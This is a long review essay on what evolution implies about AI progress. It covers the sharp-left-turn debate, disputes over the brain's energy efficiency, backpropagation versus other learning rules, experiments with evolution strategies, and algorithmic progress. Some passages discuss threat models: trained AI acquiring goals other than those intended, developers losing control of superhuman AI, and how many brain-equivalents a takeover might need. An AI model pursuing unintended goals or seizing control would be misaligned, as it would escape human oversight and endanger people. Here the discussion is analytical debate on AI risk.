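Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought its main claim went much too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he asks readers to imagine that humans had instead improved gradually over millions of years, with no leap. He says everyone would take that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. He argues that if a smooth history would have counted against a sudden jump, the actual history must count for one.

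Pope answered in the comments with probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes such leaps. Then

odds of G after the leap = odds of G before × P(leap | G) / P(leap | not G)

Suppose someone initially gives G a 20% chance and thinks the leap was certain if G is true. If the leap had only a 5% chance if G is false, then the fact that it happened raises the probability of G to 83%. Pope holds that the arrival of culture made the leap practically certain whether or not G is true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. He adds that he cannot take Mowshowitz's imagined history into account, because a world in which culture arrived without a leap would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning works.

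Mowshowitz agreed that if the leap was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanism that made it inevitable and leave evolution out, but he did not think the case was that clear. A half-persuaded reader, who gives the leap a 50% chance without G, should raise the probability of G from 20% to 33%. For that reader, human history is weak evidence for a general tendency, which seems a fairer summary than "no evidence".

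Mowshowitz is more persuasive about speed. He thinks AI systems doing AI research closely resemble humans teaching humans, the mechanism Pope credits with the leap. If one AI could do the work of a human researcher, developers could run many copies at high speed, and he sees no reason why that would not accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. He notes that farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, and he expects the next stage to take years at most. But this is an extrapolation from growth rates, much like Hanson's in 2008, and it does not depend on natural selection being a poor designer.

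Byrnes returned to the subject in a January 2025 review. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to provide many detailed lessons, but he does not agree that the danger of a sudden change has passed. Byrnes divides progress in science and technology into three parts: people generate ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those. He thinks Pope explained how humans pass on ideas but left out how they select and build on them.

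The importance of selection is clearest in AlphaZero, which could improve without new human data because the rules of chess determine who won each game. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean can similarly determine whether a formal proof is valid, but military strategy and economics have no equivalent. Human mathematicians built most of their subject without proof checkers, relying on a trained sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment.

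In an earlier comment to Mowshowitz, Pope had described how an AI might teach itself in the same way. A model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and the model trains on the best. The cycle can continue as long as the judge's scores track real quality. In chess they always do, but in most fields the model eventually learns to produce answers that score well without being better. Byrnes replies that a judge can improve too, since people who spend years on mathematics get better at telling good ideas from bad ones even when nobody gives them the answers.

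The two also disagree about how much new data an AI would need. Pope expects the need for experiments to limit how far an AI can get beyond existing knowledge. Byrnes answers that scientists use theories and hunches to choose which experiments are worth running, and that some make far more progress per measurement than others. Both could be right in different fields, since drug trials are hard to speed up but a mathematical proof requires no experiments.

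Byrnes thought that the models publicly available at the time had some discernment but could not accumulate what they worked out. A model might notice a mistake while answering a question, but the correction disappeared when the conversation ended. He expected that later systems would learn continuously and keep the results, and he called the change to such systems the sharp left turn. He pointed out that humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with about the same brains. He guessed that the change in AI would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

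Byrnes also wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, though he half expected this to be out of date by the time anyone read it. AI systems have since proved several. This shows that AI can go well beyond existing human knowledge in a field where proof checkers can verify the results. It is weaker evidence about fields without such a check, which are the main subject of his argument.

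### Evidence about ability and evidence about goals

Much of this dispute concerns what goals AI systems will have, which is a separate question from how capable they will become. Yudkowsky has used evolution as evidence on both questions. *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that evolution did not give people its own goal, a point that became central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's fourth chapter compares natural selection with gradient descent to show that training a system for one goal can leave it with others.

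Critics of this comparison raise different issues from those that matter for ability. Pope argues that modern people are not ancient people placed in a new environment. Each generation learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs, and their different behavior is unsurprising. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder, who picks a trait on purpose. Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives early humans a learning algorithm and a set of drives, including a taste for sugar. She returns after 100,000 years to find ice cream and video games. He thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way, even if they design their systems deliberately.

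The two uses of evolution also need different assumptions. The argument about ability assumes that natural selection is a poor designer and that engineers or gradient descent can do much better. The argument about goals assumes that gradient descent shapes a system's goals about as loosely as selection did. Both assumptions can be true, since a process can be much better at producing ability without being better at controlling goals, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

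Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the analogy has limits. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, states that love and friendship evolved because of features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. Human ancestors had to cooperate and find mates in small groups, whereas current AIs learn from text and artificial tasks. Such a difference can make an AI's goals less human without changing how capable it is.

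## 2022 to 2024: The case that evolution left the brain close to optimal

Hanson, Christiano and Pope mostly disputed what follows from evolution's weakness, but Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting the graphics processors that train AI models, disputed that the brain is a poor design. He made his case on LessWrong in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). In his view, evolution found a simple, general learning algorithm and ran it on hardware about as good as ten watts allow. If he is right, an AI could gain little by rewriting itself.

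### One learning algorithm or many evolved programs

Cannell traces Yudkowsky's low opinion of the brain to the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, who described the mind as a collection of specialized programs, each evolved for a task such as recognizing faces or finding food. Evolutionary tinkering would produce such a patchwork, and the known errors in human reasoning look like faults in it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues instead that genes specify the learning machinery, the rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. On this view, many reasoning errors only reflect what people have not had the time or motivation to learn. That would weaken one of the two reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2008 for expecting the brain's software to be poor.

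The best evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed edge-detecting cells like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes largely in the visual cortex. Cannell adds that one general algorithm takes less DNA to specify than many specialized ones.

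A critic replied under the essay that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can cause lasting face blindness, and that many mammals show complex behavior right after birth. Cannell answered that damage to the brain's hardware also destroys the software learned on it, and that small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning. The ferret experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but not how well it learns, because a general algorithm can also be wasteful.

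In 2023 Cannell made a stronger version of the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, writing that intelligence is easy. He argued that evolution found the basic method several times, that researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s, and that the rest takes enormous amounts of computation. He regarded the success of the GPT models as confirmation, but one reader asked why their success should rule out an undiscovered algorithm that needs far less computation.

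### What the brain spends on one operation

Cannell's most detailed argument is about energy. An animal that does the same thinking on less food benefits immediately, so natural selection can make this improvement in small steps, without foresight. In *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains* (2014), the neuroscientist Laughlin also held that neurons must use energy efficiently and that this need shapes how brains are organized.

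To measure how close the brain comes to a physical limit, both sides start from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain that runs on 20 watts therefore has enough power for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, perform roughly 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. That is enough for 7 million to 70 million erasures per operation, which looks wasteful. In 2008, Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about a factor of a million from the limit, and he repeated the estimate in 2021.

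Cannell answers in *Brain Efficiency* that no practical device can work at Landauer's minimum. A bit stored with so little energy is wrong about half the time. Using 0.1 electronvolts reduces the error rate to about 1%, and using 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum, makes errors negligible.

A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, representing both by numbers of charged particles. With N particles the random noise is about √N, so a precision of b bits, or 2^b distinguishable levels, takes around 2^(2b) particles. For 8 bits that is about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication takes 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, or half a million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. All the brain's synapses would then need between 0.16 and 1.6 watts.

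The signals must also travel. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of pieces one nanometer long, each of which uses up energy to pass on a bit. His figures imply about a million kilometers of wiring (10^18 nanometers), carrying 10 bits a second:

10 bits per second × 10^18 nm × 10^-19 joules per bit per nm = 1 watt

Arithmetic and wiring together thus require 1 to 3 watts. The brain uses 10 watts by Cannell's estimate and 20 by the usual one, so on this accounting it uses at most about 10 or 20 times the minimum power possible.

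The result depends heavily on the assumed precision. At 5 bits, the average Cannell cites for synapses in one part of the brain, about 1,000 particles would be enough, and the arithmetic would need a sixty-fourth of the energy. He replies that the largest and most precise synapses account for most of the total.

### The physicists' objections

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil objected to every step of Cannell's argument. A device can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so erasing even a very reliable bit requires only Landauer's minimum energy. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, around 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard disk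 drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which throw energy away at each step, as brains and all commercial chips do. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This is a large concession, because a limit on one type of machine doesn't constrain an engineer, or an AI, that can choose another type.

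Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis, then offered money to anyone who would check it, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky made a simpler objection. One signal at a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and sends thousands of ions through the cell's membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back. He could not see how this came within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell said that a synapse also stores its strength and adjusts it during learning, and that all this takes many particles. Yudkowsky replied that this still did not explain why the brain needs 10,000.

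The wiring model did worst. A participant called spxtr tested it against an ordinary coaxial cable 100 meters long. If one watt goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The loss is

0.906 watts / (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 mm) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per mm

Cannell's lower bound was 10^-14, nearly 200 times as much. He pointed out that such a cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip or a nerve fiber and saves energy by taking up space. He may well be right, but then the bound describes a trade-off between size and energy.

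Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explained the losses in real chips differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a clear signal down a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is easier. Since losses grow with the square of the voltage, the wires waste about 500,000 times more energy than they have to (500/0.7, squared). Byrnes knew of several ways to avoid this in principle but did not expect any of them to be used in manufacturing soon. Cannell later regretted calling his limit "fundamental", but he still thought it significant that nerve fibers and chip wires use similar amounts of energy over the same distance despite their very different origins.

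In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel named Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil as winners and wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view. Two physicists had expressed similar doubts before the dispute began. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected a neuron sending one bit along its fiber to be very far from the theoretical limit, though he considered some other processes in cells very efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit.

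Despite these objections, a weaker version of Cannell's claim could still be true. Evolution may have produced brain hardware that would be hard to improve much within the limits of living cells, body temperature and ten watts of power.

### Whether the power budget matters

AI developers are not limited to ten watts. Byrnes remarked in the prize thread that he did not much care who was right about energy. A human-level AI that used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Developers would run out of chips long before they ran out of power.

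Cannell replied by estimating the power needed to match a whole civilization. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he defined the scenario he disputed as an AI going from the ability of one person to that of a civilization within days or less. If matching one brain takes 10 kilowatts, matching ten billion takes 100 terawatts, and he put world energy production at under 5 terawatts. Efficiency gains would have to make up the difference, so his argument depends on whether such gains are possible. Byrnes doubted that a takeover would need anywhere near ten billion brains and thought 5,000 might be enough.

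Cannell also answers Yudkowsky's point that neurons are about a million times slower than transistors. A machine built like the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and 10 megawatts at a billion, so evolution saved energy by keeping the brain slow and giving it a huge memory. He infers that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* observed that this conclusion depends on the word "equivalent", because an AI can have far more hardware than fits in a skull. Ten megawatts is a small part of what a modern data center uses. Cannell's limits therefore give reason to doubt that an AI could multiply its ability many times over on the machines it started with, but they still allow AI that is much faster and more capable than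 people.

### From efficient hardware to efficient learning

None of these calculations measures how well the brain learns. Cannell connects the two by arguing that the process that optimized the brain's hardware also optimized its wiring and learning algorithms, over the same period. This reverses Yudkowsky's 2008 inference from wasteful hardware to wasteful software, and it is no stronger. Any animal that wastes energy needs more food, and many small changes can reduce the waste. A better learning rule might require several changes at once, or benefit only animals that live long enough to use it. Selection could therefore have made the brain's hardware efficient while leaving its learning algorithms far from optimal.

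Cannell's one direct argument about circuits concerns vision. People recognize what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. Recognition therefore takes only 10 to 100 stages, and it is hard to imagine a much shorter route. But this measures how fast a trained brain works, and gives little evidence of how much experience it needed to get there. *Brain Efficiency* concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. It also leaves aside the quality of the methods people learn to think with.

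### Do trained networks become brain-like?

Cannell's other argument about software is that a solution is probably good if evolution and engineering converge on it by different routes. Artificial networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors in their first layers, much like cells in the first visual area of the cortex. Some networks also split their processing into two streams, as the brain does.

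The brain does have edge detectors, but they are weak evidence about its learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reports that many different learning algorithms produce the same features from suitable images. Edges are a compact way to describe a photograph. If good and bad learning rules both discover this, edge detectors do not show which kind of rule the brain has. Evolution and engineers also did not arrive at edge detectors fully independently, since engineers modeled early vision networks on the visual cortex.

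Convergence also predicts that networks should grow more like the brain as they improve. For years, networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, where monkeys and humans recognize objects. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that this trend had reversed, and that the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting those neurons. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, there seem to be good ways of recognizing objects that the brain does not use.

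The comparison is harder to interpret for language models. Cannell notes that they share many human quirks, such as being poor at long multiplication and open to flattery, and says he predicted this. He attributes the resemblance to training on human writing, which he says partly copies human minds. If so, the resemblance comes from the data and doesn't show that two separate searches found the same optimum.

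Byrnes agrees that much of the brain is one general learning system, but he thinks it works fundamentally differently from deep learning. If he is right, the brain's method could still be better or worse than the one engineers use.

### Hinton's change of mind

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much to make backpropagation the standard way to train neural networks, came to suspect that the brain learns by a worse method. Backpropagation calculates the slopes used in gradient descent by starting from the error in a network's output and working backward through the layers to find how much each connection contributed. Few neuroscientists think the brain does exactly this, because synapses carry signals in one direction and backpropagation requires error signals to return through connections of matching strength.

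At a panel held by CBMM, a center at MIT for research on brains and machines, Hinton described an "epiphany" he had had that spring. While looking for ways to make computing use less energy, he realized that digital networks trained by backpropagation might be better than brains, because they pack far more knowledge into far fewer connections. He concluded that they are probably a better form of intelligence that could not evolve because it uses too much energy, so people had to build it.

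According to the abstract of Hinton's lecture in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), analog hardware can run on very little power, but it needs a learning algorithm that can exploit the quirks of each piece of hardware without an accurate model of them. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, adds that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for such hardware. On this account, the pressure to save energy, which Cannell takes as a sign of a well-designed brain, led evolution to produce a weaker learning algorithm.

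Part of Hinton's case does not depend on the learning rule. Thousands of identical digital copies can each study different data and then average what they have learned. Brains cannot do this because no two are wired alike, and this would be an enormous advantage for digital models even if both used the same rule. His point about packing knowledge is more relevant to the learning rule, but brains and models face different problems. A brain with 10^14 synapses lives for about 2 × 10^9 seconds, so it has about 50,000 synapses for every second of experience. A language model has far fewer connections and reads far more text than any person could. Backpropagation may be better at fitting a lot of information into a small network and still be worse at learning from little experience.

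### Prospective configuration

Yuhang Song, Beren Millidge and colleagues tested a rule suited to that second problem in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. Under backpropagation, a network changes its connections, and its activity changes as a result. In what they call prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity pattern the network ought to have produced, and the connections then change to make that pattern more likely next time. Several established models of the cortex behave this way.

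Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it smells the salmon as usual. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led the bear to expect sound. One of these, from the sight of the river, also supports the expectation of smell, so the bear now expects the smell of salmon less too.

A tiny network shows the size of the effect. Let one neuron stand for the river. It drives a middle neuron, which drives one output for sound and one for smell, and every connection has a strength of 1. Under prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles at the value that makes the total squared mismatch with its neighbors as small as possible, which is 2/3. The connection to sound then weakens, and the connection to smell grows stronger to compensate for the less active middle neuron. With step sizes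 chosen so that both rules correct the sound about equally (0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration), one step gives:

| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear finds | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Song and colleagues compared the two rules in conditions that animals commonly face, mostly with networks that classified small pictures. Prospective configuration learned better when examples came one at a time, when there were few of them, and when the right answers kept changing. Networks trained with it forgot less when they alternated between two tasks. Prospective configuration also did better on simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart.

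The rule also reproduced some odd results from experiments on animals and people. In one, rats learned to expect a shock when a noise and a light came together. Researchers then showed them the light alone, without a shock, until they stopped fearing it, and the rats became more afraid of the noise. Backpropagation cannot easily explain this, because it doesn't change the noise's connections when there is no noise. A network that first infers what its neurons should be doing can still adjust those connections. This is evidence that brains use something like prospective configuration, although researchers have proposed other theories of animal learning to explain such effects.

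These tests weaken Hinton's conclusion as a general claim about learning rules. They do not overturn it for large models, because the networks were small and the method is slow on ordinary computers, where the neurons must settle before every change to the connections. Later work has dealt mostly with the size of the networks. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2025), Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that the family of networks to which Song's belong performed as well on image tasks as networks trained by backpropagation at modest depth, but worse at greater depth. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues then reported in *μPC* (2025) that they had trained such networks with more than 100 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. The largest language models still learn by backpropagation.

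## 2017 to 2026: Experiments comparing evolutionary search, gradient descent and deliberate design

Evolutionary search can train the same neural networks as backpropagation, so comparing the two is one way to measure how weak blind search is. In evolutionary search, a computer makes random changes to a design, tests the variants and favors the better ones. Theory suggests that this takes vastly more trials than following a gradient calculated by backpropagation. Yet in several experiments since 2017, evolutionary search has done much better than the theory seems to imply.

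### One random direction among a billion

The gradient is the direction in which a small step improves a network fastest. A random step of the same length, at an angle θ to the gradient, gains only cos θ times as much. In a network with d parameters, cos² θ averages 1/d, so a typical random step has about 1/√d of the effect of a step along the gradient. With a billion parameters, that is about 1/32,000. Half of all random steps make the network worse. *Hyper-ES* (2026) notes that in a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every random change is close to 90 degrees from the useful direction.

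Testing more directions helps only slowly. If a computer tries n random changes and averages them, giving more weight to those that helped more, the combined step has

cos² θ ≈ n / (n + d)

For d = 10^9, a thousand trials give one millionth and a billion trials give one half. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient with about as much computation as three runs of the network, so the billion trials take over 300 million times as much. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) derives a similar penalty for a single table of parameters with *a* rows and *b* columns, where the variance of the estimate grows with *ab* + 1. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, *ab* + 1 is about 17 million.

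This comparison applies when backpropagation can calculate the gradient of the quantity that matters, as it can when a language model predicts the next word. A video game only returns a score, and no formula connects that score to the network's parameters. Reinforcement learning, like evolutionary search, then has to estimate the gradient from trials, so its advantage is smaller. Most of the experiments in which evolutionary search does well use tasks of this kind.

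### Evolving networks from scratch

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks with a method from the 1970s. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network and adds random noise to the parameters of each. Every copy attempts the task, and the original network's parameters are then shifted toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. On most Atari video games, the method matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called A3C but needed 3 to 10 times as much play. Because it skipped backpropagation, it used about a third of the computation for the same amount of play. With roughly equal computation overall, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

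A 3- to 10-fold penalty is tiny compared with the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues explain that a problem's difficulty depends on its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that affect the result. If a programmer duplicates every input of a simple model, the number of parameters doubles, but the problem is no harder because each pair of parameters acts as one.

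*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a genetic algorithm, which is closer to natural selection than evolution strategies are because it does not average the variants. Each generation had 1,000 networks with over 4 million parameters each. The best networks became parents, and their offspring were copies with random mutations. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and the reinforcement learning method DQN each had the best score on three, while A3C, another reinforcement learning method, had the best score on four. The genetic algorithm played five times as many frames as DQN but ran much faster.

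These results depend heavily on which games were tested. Pure random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best one, beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six. On two games, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score within one generation, when selection had hardly begun. Evidently the games were easier than they looked, or the reinforcement learning methods of the time handled them badly.

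*AutoML-Zero* (2020) applied evolutionary search to the learning algorithm itself. Starting from empty programs, random changes and selection produced neural networks that learned by gradient descent. When the search started from an existing algorithm, it adapted the algorithm to the task, for example by reducing the step size during training. People had chosen the mathematical operations available to the programs, and the tasks were small enough to test huge numbers of programs. Within those limits, blind search can discover gradient descent, so only a fairly weak search, or one with badly suited operations, would miss good learning rules altogether.

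### Tuning language models with 30 variants

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search to fine-tune (further train) language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, testing only 30 variants per round. Researchers had long assumed that the method would fail on networks with billions of parameters. In the task, Countdown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The team compared evolutionary search with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods, and gave each method the same number of attempts at training problems.

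| Correct answers on Countdown | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average of all seven models | 7.7% | 25.6% | 29.1% | 44.1% |

In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of the attempts to match reinforcement learning. The team had also tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. Even 30 variants may be more than necessary. Cho and Han improved capable models with two variants after changing how the method converts scores into weights (*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

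None of this refutes the dimension argument. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that for each unit by which a 7-billion-parameter model moves in the useful direction, it moves

√(7 × 10^9 / 30) ≈ 15,000

units in irrelevant ones. That is the ratio the theory predicts. Training succeeds anyway because the irrelevant movement does hardly any harm. A trained language model has a vast number of directions in which its parameters can drift without changing its answers much. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already found that fine-tuning works about as well when it can change a model in only a small number of dimensions.

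Dailey and colleagues also trained a model on small Sudoku puzzles. After some training, all 30 variants in a round usually scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. The model has so many dimensions that random variants all lie at almost the same distance from it, so the random disturbance lowers their scores by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score indicate which variants moved slightly in a helpful direction. Averaging combines these small movements and cancels much of the noise. When the team instead took a small step toward the best of the 30 variants, the model improved less.

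Natural selection also depends on relative success, and recombination lets a population combine many slight advantages, as in MacKay's model. But evolution strategies can test a large change and then adopt a small fraction of it, or move in the opposite direction from a variant that failed, whereas an animal carries its mutations at full size.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) went further and removed the repeated rounds of selection. The method made 5,000 random changes to a trained language model, kept the 50 best variants and combined their answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same training computation. However, some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers, and voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer. Random changes to larger models produced useful variants more often.

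In a small experiment in the same study, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines, and then made 1,000 randomly changed copies of it. Some of the copies continued a given straight line well. When they skipped the initial training, none of the copies came close. Random search works near a trained model because gradient descent has already done the difficult part of the search.

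Evolutionary search can also do the main training of a language model, but less efficiently. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports training a model that calculates only with whole numbers, which do not suit ordinary gradients, and reports that this was possible only with very large populations. The inefficiency claim is therefore strongest for the main training of large networks, where a gradient can be calculated and good solutions are rare. It is weakest for adjusting a system that already works, which is also a large part of what natural selection does.

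### Variation with some foresight

Evolutionary search does not have to be blind. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model writes the mutations. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind reported that the system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also found faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

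A rough calculation shows how much informed proposals can reduce the number of tests. Suppose an improvement to a 1,000-character program requires changing ten particular characters at once, and each could change to any of 99 others. There are about 2 × 10^43 ways to change ten characters, so random mutation would practically never find the right one. A language model that suggests the right change once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand tests. Yudkowsky's programmer had the same advantage over evolution. The model is often wrong, however, and selection removes its mistakes.

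People still provide much of the direction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining the goals they gave AlphaEvolve, because they discovered unstated requirements only when they saw its results.

Machines have also begun to find better learning rules than those people had designed. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a computer learn a reinforcement learning rule from toy problems. The rule also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best methods. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* noted that searches with little built-in structure had not yet outperformed handmade rules. In 2025, a team led by Oh reported in *Nature* that a machine-discovered rule had beaten existing ones on the standard set of Atari games and had also done well on tasks not used in the search.

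This is an important exception to the record Byrnes described in 2021, when people had designed every well-known learning algorithm. The search used gradients to calculate how changing the rule would affect the agents that learned with it, so this is not a success for blind variation. People also designed the search and decided what information the rule could use.

### How fast people improve learning algorithms

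Deliberate design has a much longer record with language models. Researchers usually measure its progress by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the requirement halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Such estimates put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. That period is shorter than one human generation, and a mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread.

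*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines which inventions produced this gain. Its experiments, which compared small models with and without individual improvements, explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Another was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of training. With these included, the study accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain.

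The gain from a new method can depend on scale. If a new method with computation C does as well as an old method with C^1.2, in units where the two are equal at C = 1, the gain is C^0.2, which is tenfold at C = 10^5 and a hundredfold at C = 10^10. A small laboratory and a large one could therefore measure very different progress from the same invention.

The 2024 study had treated this possible effect as negligible because including it in a model did not improve the fit to the published data. The 2025 experiments are more direct evidence, although their conclusions about large models are extrapolated from small ones.

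The answer matters for the speed claim, which often assumes that an AI could improve its own software without waiting for new chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, the gain available at a fixed amount of computation depends on how large that amount is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which ability equals either the quality of the algorithms or the computation available for training, whichever is smaller. Once computation is the smaller, better algorithms add nothing until it catches up. The limit is less strict in practice, and the largest laboratories already have enormous computing power. But if the benefits of the best inventions appear only at large scale, researchers also need large experiments to discover them.

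### Choosing experiments

An AI that takes over research might get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 always carried it out, to separate the choice of experiments from coding skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of 24 human experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts set the human standard.

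If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

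The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches the expert's score but doesn't count any improvement beyond it. For an intelligence explosion, how far AI can surpass experts matters at least as much as how quickly it catches up with them.

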